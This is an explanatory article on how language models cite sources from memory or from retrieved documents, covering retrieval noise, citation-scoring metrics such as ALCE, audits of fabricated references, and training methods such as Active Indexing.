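# Citing from Memory or from Retrieved Documents: How Each Holds Up When Retrieval Is Poor

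## What are internal citations, external citations and retrieval noise?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can cite documents to support their answers. For an *internal citation*, the model names a document from its training data, relying on memory. An *external citation* points to a document that a search system fetched when the user asked the question. When citing from memory, the model can give a title that has nothing to do with the claim or that belongs to no real document. *Retrieval noise* is any fault in what the search system returns, such as the wrong documents.

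*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of when the United States broke away from England. A model with no search tool might write that the US declared independence on 2 July 1776 and that the Treaty of Paris followed on 3 September 1783, then cite a title it remembers from training, such as "American Revolution". In the paper's setup, software first fetches a few 100-word passages, numbers them and places them above the question. The model then gives the same answer, with passage numbers 1 and 2 after the declaration and 3 after the treaty. A *hybrid system* can cite from memory or from the passages. If the search found the declaration but nothing about the treaty, the system could cite a passage for 1776 and a remembered title for 1783.

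### Memory and search

The version with numbered passages is a case of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a design that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, named. They joined a text generator with 400 million trained weights to a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million passages. The weights they called *parametric memory*, and the term has come to mean whatever a model can state from its weights alone, with no document in front of it. For a question $x$, their system scores a possible answer $y$ by summing over the top few retrieved passages $z$:

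$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to the passage. The second is the probability that the generator, with weights $\theta$, writes the answer after reading the question and that passage. Many later systems drop the sum and put the top passages into the prompt together. Either way, every answer from a RAG system depends on the generator's weights as well as the retrieved documents.

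The retriever needs some measure of how well a passage fits a question. *Sparse retrieval* matches words. Its standard formula is BM25, which *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives as:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D) = \sum_{x \in Q} TF(x,Q)\, IDF(x,D)\, \frac{TF(x,D)\,(k_1+1)}{TF(x,D) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

The score rises with the number of times each word $x$ of the question $Q$ occurs in the document $D$ (its term frequency, $TF$), though each further occurrence adds less. $IDF$ gives rare words more weight than common ones. The score also adjusts for the document's length relative to the average, $|D|/L$, so that a long document does not score higher just because it contains more words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set the strength of these effects.

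*Dense retrieval* is designed to match meaning. One neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and another does the same for the question. The retriever then returns the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the question's. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". BM25 does not count those words as a match. Their dense retriever placed a passage with the answer in its top five for 65.2% of questions, against 42.9% for BM25. It did worse than BM25 on SQuAD, one of their five datasets, where it placed such a passage in its top twenty for 63.2% of questions, against 68.8% for BM25. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the passages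 and reused their words, which helps BM25.

This gap between the retrievers affects how to interpret the main experiment comparing memory with retrieval, in *CITE PRETRAIN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The experiment gives the model five documents and varies *retrieval quality*, the share that comes from the dense retriever, with BM25 supplying the rest. At a retrieval quality of 0, the model therefore gets BM25's top five documents, which are considerably better than five useless ones.

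### Two meanings of "internal citation"

In Huang and colleagues' strict use of the term, the model receives a question and no documents, and must output statements, each paired with the titles of training documents that support it. Software limits the titles it can output to those in the training collection, so it cannot invent one. When asked how scientists could be certain that the skeleton from a Leicester car park was Richard III's, the model mentioned the curved spine and cited "Richard III of England", then cited other titles for the head wounds and the DNA match. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues had already posed the same task in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), calling it "intrinsic source citation" and using a collection of made-up biographies.

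A reader can look such a title up. That does take access to the right collection, because many web pages had no usable title and Huang and colleagues had a language model write one. Nor does a real title guarantee any support. To the question of why online communities crumble as they gain popularity, the model gave a sound answer and cited, three times, a document about the far right in Canada. (The models that Huang and colleagues trained have 14 billion parameters or fewer, well below the size of leading commercial systems.)

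*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "internal citation" differently, to mean a passage that the model writes from memory and offers as a reference, with a confidence score that estimates how likely the passage is to be true. In the paper's example, the question is which Olivia Rodrigo album includes the songs "vampire" and "obsessed", and the retrieved documents bear on only one of the two conditions, so the model supplies the missing information from memory. *Recited reference* is a clearer name for such a passage. It identifies no source, so a reader who doubts it must check the fact from scratch.

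A checker is in a similar position. With a title, it can fetch a text that exists independently of the answer and compare the two. A recited reference comes from the same weights as the answer, so it can fully support the answer even when both are wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore also test the facts in the recited passage and compare the result with the stated confidence.

A citation can also be external when a model produces the document's name from memory. In *generative retrieval*, a model learns to turn a question directly into document identifiers, without an index of embeddings. A separate model then reads those documents and writes the answer. Huang and colleagues count this as external citation because the model that answers has not absorbed the knowledge and relies on the documents it is given. Khalifa and colleagues add that an identifier in generative retrieval points to a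 document likely to contain an answer, while an identifier in their own task points to a document that contains the answer the model has already given.

One method falls between internal and external citation. Khalifa and colleagues describe earlier work in which Google's PaLM model learned to output an answer together with the address of a supporting Wikipedia page. They classify it as a variation of RAG with the language model as retriever, but by Huang and colleagues' test it looks closer to internal citation, because no second model reads the page before answering. For any system, it is useful to ask whether the model that wrote the answer had the document's text in its input.

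### What can be wrong with the retrieved set

The simplest fault is *missing evidence*, which is common and means that the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages from a dense retriever covered 56.8% of the required answers. On ELI5, a set of mostly how-and-why questions from Reddit, the top five BM25 passages covered 9.6% of the claims in the reference answers.

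When a retriever runs out of useful passages, it still fills the remaining places, sometimes with *irrelevant text*, which is about another subject. This is less harmful than it sounds. In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 multiple-choice questions with the right passage always in the prompt. It scored 86.6% with that passage alone and 88.7% when they added off-topic documents.

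*Near-miss distractors* share the question's topic and lack its answer. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son. They also propose a way to measure the pull of such a passage $p$ on a given model. The prompt tells the model to answer question $q$ from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not in it, and the distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

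$$DE_q(p) = 1 - p^{LLM}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

By this measure, irrelevant passages from a strong retriever are more distracting than those from a weak one, and the highest-ranked are the most distracting. A good retriever returns an irrelevant passage because it resembles an answer, and that resemblance also misleads the model. Better retrieval therefore leaves fewer irrelevant passages, but the remaining ones are more likely to mislead the model. *NOVA* (2026) further divides near misses into passages about the right entity, the same relation between other entities, and the same broad theme.

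*False text* is on topic but states a wrong answer. Researchers often call it counterfactual noise and usually create it for the test. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it did by far the most damage. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 45.6%, below the 51.6% the same model reached with no documents, even though the right passage was still in the prompt. The false answers were also among the multiple-choice options, which may have made the drop larger. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) object that much of the earlier work sorted documents only into relevant and irrelevant, which left no category for relevant documents that are wrong.

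*Stale pages* were once correct. Wu and colleagues count outdated knowledge as a form of false text, but it is worth separating because a stale page can come from a reputable source and contain no error that a reader could spot without knowing the date. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, reports that retrievers returned outdated documents at rates consistently above 50%, and that these documents harmed answers far more than distracting passages did.

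Wu and colleagues list other kinds of noise, including misspellings, stray code and questions with a false premise. These are faults in the writing or the question more than in the search.

### Scoring an answer and its citations

*Answer correctness* measures how well the answer matches a reference, regardless of its citations. For ASQA, Gao and colleagues count how many of the expected short answers appear word for word in the output. For ELI5, they count how many of three reference claims the output supports.

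To score citations they built ALCE, a benchmark whose protocol many later studies follow. It relies on an *entailment model*, a classifier that receives two texts and outputs 1 if the first establishes the second and 0 otherwise. ALCE uses one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. The protocol treats each sentence of the answer as a claim (in list answers, each item) and applies these rules:

- *Citation recall.* A claim scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. The answer's recall is the average over its claims.
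- *Citation precision.* A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage does not entail the claim alone and the claim's other citations entail it without that passage. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose that an answer about American independence makes three claims and gives four citations, to passages A, B, C and D.

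| Claim | Cited passage and its content | Recall of the claim | Precision of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress voted for independence on 2 July 1776 | A: the vote, with its date | 1 | 1 |
| (same claim) | B: the break with Britain in 1776, with no day | | 0 |
| The Treaty of Paris was signed on 3 September 1783 | C: the signing, with its date | 1 | 1 |
| Britain recognised the United States in that treaty | D: the French alliance with the Americans | 0 | 0 |

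Recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/4. Researchers often merge the two into *citation F1*, their harmonic mean, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) writes as:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here it comes to 4/7, or about 0.57.

The zero for passage B is debatable. B gives the right year and would reassure a reader, but it does not establish the full claim, and A does so without it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model cannot recognise partial support. Their human graders could, and they gave credit to a citation that supported only part of a claim, provided the claim was fully supported overall. Under that rule B would count, raising precision to 3/4 and F1 to about 0.71 for the same answer. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar real case, in which ALCE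 marked a reasonable citation as redundant because it covered only one of the facts in its sentence. ALCE agreed with human judgements on 85.1% of its recall decisions and 77.6% of its precision decisions. When it marked a citation as irrelevant, the human graders agreed only about two times in three, so small differences in citation precision between systems deserve little weight.

The third claim in the example is true but scores zero. Conversely, a faithful citation of a false or outdated page gets full marks for citation, and only the correctness score can reveal the error. The correctness score also helps detect answers written to game the citation score. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer and cited that passage, this method scored 98.7% on citation recall and precision. Its correctness on ASQA was 18.9%, less than half of ChatGPT's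 score.

Huang and colleagues adapt the protocol to whole documents. GPT-4.1 splits a long answer into claims, and a citation counts as correct if any 512-token chunk of the cited document entails its claim. For questions about a single fact, they skip entailment and check whether the cited title matches that of the one reference document. This check is strict, since in 7% of the cases they examined, the model had cited a different document that did support its answer.

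### Support and origin

All of these scores measure *support* (whether the cited text backs the claim), not *origin* (whether the model got the claim from that text), so a model with a perfect F1 may still have taken its claims from elsewhere. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, using clues in the passages or its own weights. Khalifa and colleagues consider it a major limitation of RAG that the model isn't guaranteed to rely on the text it retrieves.

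In one method that Gao and colleagues tested, ChatGPT answered without any documents, and software then attached to each sentence the best match among 100 retrieved passages. On ASQA, 26.7% of the sentences had full support, even though the model wrote them without access to the passages. A citation that supports an answer not based on it is *post-rationalised*, and it cannot be distinguished from other citations by the support score alone.

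Internal citations have the same problem. Huang and colleagues point to research which found that the training examples that most influence a model's output may not be the ones that contain the fact. Their training method, Active Indexing, aims to tie each fact to the title of its document, but this sometimes fails. Part of the training collection consists of invented documents written after the base model's training had ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen their contents anywhere else. When asked for the date of the last game in Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, the model answered correctly but cited the Wikipedia page "Copenhagen", although it must have learned the date from an invented article on intramural sports.

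## How reliable are references a model recalls without special training?

A model with no training in citation and no search tool can usually name the famous works in a field, but many of the other references it lists are garbled or do not exist. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references in its short literature reviews, and GPT-4 18%. Fabrication rates in audits of later models vary even more widely.

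### What the audits found

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models without web access for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser required at least eight papers per answer and told the models to list only papers they were confident existed. Software then searched for each of the 69,557 resulting references in the scholarly databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. By this count, the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

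Those rates depend heavily on the matching rule. The software compared each reference with database records and computed a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\,(0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

$T$ is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. $A$ is the overlap between the author lists, and $Y$ is the agreement between the years. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored 80 or more. A reference with the right authors and year but a partly correct title ($T = 0.5$) scores 70 and counts as fabricated, although a reader could probably find the paper in a minute. A reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 80 and counts as real.

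To check the rule, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references. All 75 from the group scoring 80 or more existed. So did 8 of the 75 that scored below 65, which is a modest error. The larger problem is the band from 65 to 79, where 71 of 75 existed and the headline rates treat every one as fabricated. Lowering the threshold to 65 changes the results a good deal:

| Model | Fabricated, threshold 80 | Fabricated, threshold 65 |
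|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

Across all ten models, the rate falls from 41.7% to about 17%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how many references are to works that don't exist, because the higher one also counts real papers cited with wrong details. Those errors are evidently more common than references to nonexistent works.

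Newer models were not always more reliable. At both thresholds, OpenAI's small model improved between generations while Anthropic's got worse. GPT-5-mini listed only about half as many references as most of the others, which may have helped it, since a model that lists only the papers it knows best has fewer chances to make errors. Naser's audit covers small and mid-tier models and leaves out the largest, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus.

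Naser also ran a control condition in which the prompt told the models not to cite papers, and no model gave any references. Naser concludes that the prompt induces fabrication, but the result shows that the models can follow that instruction. It is little evidence of what they would do without any instruction about citing.

A second large audit, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), found worse results. The team collected 331,809 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. They compared only titles and required a near-exact match. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% (DeepSeek) to 94.9% (Tencent's Hunyuan). The team checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and found that 392 were faulty, so the matching rule does not explain the high rates. With its search setting off, GPT-5 gave invalid references 42.5% of the time, although the smaller GPT-5-mini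 had the best score in Naser's audit.

The prompts probably account for some of this difference. Naser's prompt nominally allowed a model to leave out papers it was unsure of, while the *GhostCite* prompt required an exact number and did not allow an empty list. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. A fabrication rate depends on both the model and the task, so a rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

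### Why famous works survive

All ten models Naser tested fabricated more when the prompt asked for recent advances (2020–2025) than when it asked for the most important papers on the same topic. Only the direction of this result is reliable, because the paper's percentages for the two prompts are both well above the overall rate of 41.7%, which should lie between them. One likely reason is that the overall rate also includes prompts that had the model pick five papers from a supplied list. That task takes no recall, so the per-model rates above may understate how often the models fabricate references from memory.

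Xu and colleagues found the same pattern by year. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of the rise occurs because a model cannot recall a paper written after its training data ends. The rest seems to come from how often a reference appears in the training text.

A language model learns a reference as it learns any other text, by predicting it piece by piece wherever it occurs. The reference for a famous paper occurs in thousands of bibliographies in nearly the same words. An obscure paper's reference may occur only a handful of times, so the model learns fragments of it and, when a user asks for the reference, fills the gaps with whatever is likely in that field. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing in which GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a nonexistent 2010 paper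 called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Some of the listed authors are real researchers, the first words of the title come from a real paper, and the journal exists.

Niimi tested the frequency explanation by using a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in the training data. GPT-4.1 had to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, and Niimi checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were fully correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were inventions. For the references that matched a real paper, Niimi then measured how close the model's version came to the true record, using the similarity of their embeddings (1 means identical). The best-fitting line was:

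$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \ln(\text{citations})$$

Every tenfold increase in citations therefore adds about 0.2. The correlation is strong ($r = 0.75$), though a straight line only approximates the relationship. Niimi places a first turning point at around 90 citations and a plateau near 1,200, beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word.

The model recalled titles and first authors correctly even for papers with fairly low citation counts, but it recalled venues, volumes and page numbers correctly only for papers cited far more often. It had hardly learned publication years at all. These results are mildly encouraging for internal citation, which requires only the title. However, the study was small, covering one model and one discipline, and citation counts are an indirect measure of what the training data contained.

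The frequency effect also fits the differences between fields. In Naser's audit, the models fabricated 26.6% of references in AI, where most papers are free to read online and blogs discuss them at length, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where most journals require a subscription.

One might expect a model to be at its worst when asked about a paper that does not exist. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found the opposite. They asked short questions about invented papers and about real ones with fewer than 50 citations, and models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented ones. Their suggested explanation is that an obscure paper has left some trace in the weights, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented title has left none. Newer models do not necessarily guess less. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos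 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. (That test covers facts and not references, so it is only suggestive here.)

Counting how often a reference recurs is also an easy way to filter out false ones. Different models learn from overlapping text, so they tend to produce the same real papers but different false ones. In Naser's data, only 16.5% of the titles named by a single model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Repeating the prompt with one model works almost as well. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

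These figures may be somewhat too good if the count includes papers that the models picked from supplied lists, because the lists would have pushed the models towards the same real titles. The filter also discards every real paper that only one model remembered, and it keeps the famous ones, which a researcher in the field is likely to know already.

Asking a model to check references is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues showed each of 13 models 100 bibliographic entries, half of them valid, and asked which were accurate. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

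### The Wikipedia exception

Both audits asked for reading lists. Strict internal citation, where each title has to support an answer, is harder. Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, giving it three worked examples and no documents. They used ASQA and ELI5, along with SciQAG, a set of questions about facts in individual scientific papers.

| Question set | Source of the documents | Answer correctness | Citation precision |
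|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia | 52.7 | 23.0 |
| ELI5 | General web pages | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 93.0 | 0.0 |

On SciQAG, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for its answers but never named the right paper. A model can evidently answer questions well without being able to identify the source.

ASQA looks better because Wikipedia articles are usually titled after the person, place or event they cover, which is often what the question is about too. A model asked about the American Revolution can cite "American Revolution" without remembering anything about the article. Models have also seen Wikipedia titles many times in training. Even Qwen-2.5-7B, a far smaller model that Huang and colleagues had trained only to answer in the right format, reached a precision of 20.0 on ASQA, compared with 0.6 on SciQAG. A good score on Wikipedia questions is therefore weak evidence that a model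 can trace its knowledge to a source.

The two zeros do not carry equal weight. GPT-4.1 had no way of knowing the machine-written titles of many web pages behind ELI5, and Huang and colleagues could not restrict its output to valid ones. The titles of the scientific papers, by contrast, are real and public. Even under the strict title check for single-fact questions, a model with any real ability to attribute facts to papers should have managed more than zero. (Training raises these scores considerably, at least in small models.)

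### The same model with and without search

The most useful test compares the same model with and without search, because comparing different models would mix the effect of search with differences between the models. Fan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 (in its reasoning mode) and Claude Opus 4.5. They generated research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (over 1,000). The models had to support their claims with citations over three turns of conversation. An automated judge then fetched the sources and checked whether each reference was real and correct, and whether its content supported the claim.

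| Model | Search | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed roughly four-fifths of the reference failures but a much smaller share of the content failures. Even with search, over half of GPT-5.2's claims lacked support in the source it cited. Fan and colleagues point out that the models often could not open papers' PDF files. They also suggest that titles are easier to recall than findings because a paper's title appears all over the web, while its details are mostly found in the paper itself. The judge was fairly dependable, agreeing with human annotators on 97% of reference decisions and 88% of content decisions, though the humans had labelled only ten responses.

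The benefit of search also varied by subject. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5's overall failure rate fell from 44.8% without search to 33.0% with it, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Xu and colleagues found no benefit from search. The models' average rate of invalid references was 52.7% with search off and 54.8% with it on. This result deserves less weight because they controlled search through a third-party service that may not have given access to each company's full search system, and the same setting also changed how the models reasoned. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even systems with a proper search tool invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses they cited.

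A model with search may still write its references partly from memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search on, to write a complete bibliographic entry from a paper's title and author. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited papers. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on memory, since a model that looked everything up should do equally well on both.

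That is plausible, but delays in search indexing could also explain some of the larger gap. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own data, GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers was 59.7% for 2025 and 34.6% for 2026. Memory cannot account for that drop, because the model's training data ended before either year. They attribute it to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers. Separating the two causes would require running the same test with search off.

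## How can a model be trained to cite documents from memory?

A language model can learn to cite from memory if its training text names each document and makes the model practise linking that name to the facts inside. Ordinary training does little of this, so a model usually learns a fact without learning which document it came from. The two main attempts to change this both take an already trained model and train it further, first on labelled documents (*continual pretraining*) and then on example answers with citations (*instruction tuning*).

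### A first success with invented biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested their method, *source-aware training*, on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, in sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and each fact appears in only one document. The document identifier, the string that the model has to cite, joins the first three letters of each person's last name, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

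When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model did badly at citing documents that it had not also seen in instruction tuning. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model links such an identifier to the document as a whole. With the identifier at the end, the model always sees the full text before it predicts the identifier during training, but a user's question concerns a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but added about 80% more training text.

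Training software usually packs several documents into one long sequence to save computing time, but this led the model to link a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents. Blocking the model's attention across document boundaries fixed this.

For instruction tuning, Khalifa and colleagues wrote questions about half of the documents. For each question $z$, with correct answer $r$ and document identifier $c$, the training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise:

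$$\sum_{i} \log \left[ P(r_i \mid z_i; \theta)\; P(c_i \mid r_i, z_i; \theta) \right]$$

The first factor rewards the right answer, and the second rewards the right identifier given that answer. The test questions came from the other half of the documents, which the model had read but never practised citing. It answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. When the answer was right, its first choice of identifier was also right 47.3% of the time.

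This result depended on training the model on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. When the researchers instead copied individual facts into other documents, the answers improved but the citations did not. Training apparently has to pair the same identifier with the same facts in varied arrangements.

In a variant that avoids repeating the identifier, the model answers and then recites the rest of the document from memory until it reaches the identifier at the end. The model cited reasonably well and its handling of ordinary text suffered less, but the recitation makes every answer longer.

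If identifiers are made from last names, the model could choose them just by matching the last name in the question. To check for this, Khalifa and colleagues took 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same last name and compared the model's top ten identifiers for each question. The lists hardly overlapped, with an average Jaccard index of 0.08 (1 would mean identical lists). The name does provide a hint, and most of the guesses printed in the paper contain it. But the researchers used only 557 last names, so matching the name still leaves roughly 500 documents to choose from. Random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no hint, still gave 39.8%.

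### Why it did not carry over to real documents

Huang and colleagues tried the same idea on real text with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, putting the document's title after each fact as Khalifa and colleagues had done with their identifiers. Citation precision on questions about scientific papers was 2.5%, barely better than the 2.4% when the title came only at the end of each chunk of text.

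The biographies were simpler than real documents. They averaged four sentences and 57 tokens (words or parts of words), while the scientific papers averaged 5,013 tokens. A question such as "Where does Lora Johnston work?" also reuses most of the sentence that answers it, whereas a real question may ask for something the paper states in other words or spreads over several paragraphs. Placing a title after a sentence teaches the model to link the title to that exact sentence, which helps little when the fact appears in a different form. Even among the biographies, those with more facts were harder to cite.

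The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older method, because Huang and colleagues do not mention shuffling the sentences, which had been necessary for the biographies. Shuffling wouldn't suit real articles well anyway, since their sentences depend on one another.

### A collection with four kinds of document

To study the problem on realistic text, Huang and colleagues built CitePretrainBench, a collection of about 392 million tokens with a set of questions for each part:

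| Documents | Question set | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | ASQA | Several facts, from several articles |
| General web pages | ELI5 | An explanation, from several pages |
| Scientific papers | SciQAG | One fact, from one paper |
| Invented documents | RepliQA | One fact, from one document |

RepliQA is the cleanest test of the four because its documents are invented, so whatever the model knows about them should come from the new training. For SciQAG and RepliQA, the researchers also excluded the documents that the test questions were based on from instruction tuning.

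Every document needs a unique identifier, so a language model renamed any documents whose titles clashed. The researchers chose titles over other identifiers after a small experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model read a paper and had to pick the right identifier. When trained with ordinary titles, the model succeeded 53.3% of the time. Identifiers made of topic keywords gave 32.0% at best, and numbers that encoded the paper's place in a tree of topics gave 2.0%. A model with no training on the collection reached 9.7% with titles, because a title often indicates the subject of its paper.

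*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding the web address of the source, such as "en.wikipedia.org", to training documents. This helps the model learn more from the same amount of text. Scrambled addresses work just as well as real ones, probably because the label only has to show which documents belong together. However, a model that cites has to produce the label itself, and Huang and colleagues note that adding source addresses in this way does not teach a model to cite.

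### From Passive to Active Indexing

Huang and colleagues compare two ways of preparing a model to back each statement in its answer with titles.

*Passive Indexing* is the simple way. Software cuts each document into chunks of 768 tokens and puts the title after each chunk. The model is trained on the result as ordinary text and has to infer that the title is connected to the facts before it.

*Active Indexing* adds a large amount of generated practice material about the same documents, in two directions.

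*Forward augmentation* goes from source to fact. A language model picks out up to ten entities in a document, such as people, places, dates or theories. For each entity, a language model writes questions that mention the document's title and answers them from the text. For an article titled "Treaty of Paris (1783)", a question might be, "According to 'Treaty of Paris (1783)', when did Britain and the United States sign the treaty?", with the answer, "They signed it on 3 September 1783, which ended the war."

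*Backward augmentation* goes from fact to source. Software starts with a chunk of one document, searches other documents for related chunks, and forms a group of two to four. A language model then writes a question that requires information from at least two of these chunks and doesn't mention any documents. The answer gives the source document's title after each claim. With a second article titled "American Revolution", the question might be, "How long after voting for independence did the United States sign a peace treaty with Britain?" The answer would be, "Congress voted for independence on 2 July 1776 (*American Revolution*). The two countries signed a peace treaty on 3 September 1783 (*Treaty of Paris (1783)*), about seven years later."

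The real items are messier than these. One forward item places the television western *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s, although it ran in the early 1970s, and other items about the same series mostly state that the document doesn't give the requested detail. A backward item about polypropylene cites a paper on a different plastic and acknowledges the mismatch in its text. To save money, most of this material was written by small models trained on examples from GPT-4.1-mini. On RepliQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a citation precision of 30.6% with backward items from GPT-4.1-mini, but only 25.3% with a slightly larger set from a 3-billion-parameter model. Even the lower figure is far above the 2.6% reached with Passive Indexing.

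Instruction tuning follows in both cases, using ordinary questions paired with cited answers. When the model later answers a user, software limits its citations to real titles by allowing only words that continue a title in the collection. For example, if the model has written "Treaty of" in a citation, it can add "Paris" only if a title in the collection begins with "Treaty of Paris".

### How much the citations improve

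These are the citation precision scores of Qwen-2.5-7B, in per cent, after each kind of training:

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive Indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward items only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward items only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
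| Active Indexing (both) | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Active Indexing beats Passive Indexing on every set, and by 30 points on scientific papers, where even GPT-4.1 scored zero without such training. This is a large improvement on a very low base, but about seven in ten of the model's citations are still wrong by these measures, so readers can't yet rely on them.

The model's answer score on SciQAG barely rose, from 65.7 to 66.6, while its citations went from almost always wrong to right about a third of the time. A model can therefore learn to name its sources without answering much better. On RepliQA, where the facts were new to the model, the extra practice also improved the answer score, from 24.8 to 31.9.

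Most of the benefit comes from the backward items, which most resemble the final task because the model has to state a fact and then name its source. On ASQA, backward items alone did slightly better than both kinds together. Huang and colleagues describe the combination as the most effective, which is true on the other three sets, though it beat backward items alone by at most 3 points.

Forward items supply the title in the question, so it is a little surprising that they help the model recall it later. They may help because the items come in series. The title appears again in the next question, just after an answer that contains facts from the document, so the model also gets some practice going from facts to title. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, forward items alone raised precision on SciQAG only from 1.1% to 3.0%, compared with 17.6% for backward items.

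The gain is smallest on ASQA because Wikipedia titles were already easy to guess. In an early test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model named the right Wikipedia article 59.6% of the time but answered correctly only 34.7% of the time. Passive Indexing on Wikipedia barely changed the model's citations.

Active Indexing also worked on the other models that Huang and colleagues trained:

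| Model, after Active Indexing | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.0 | 25.9 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 36.2 |

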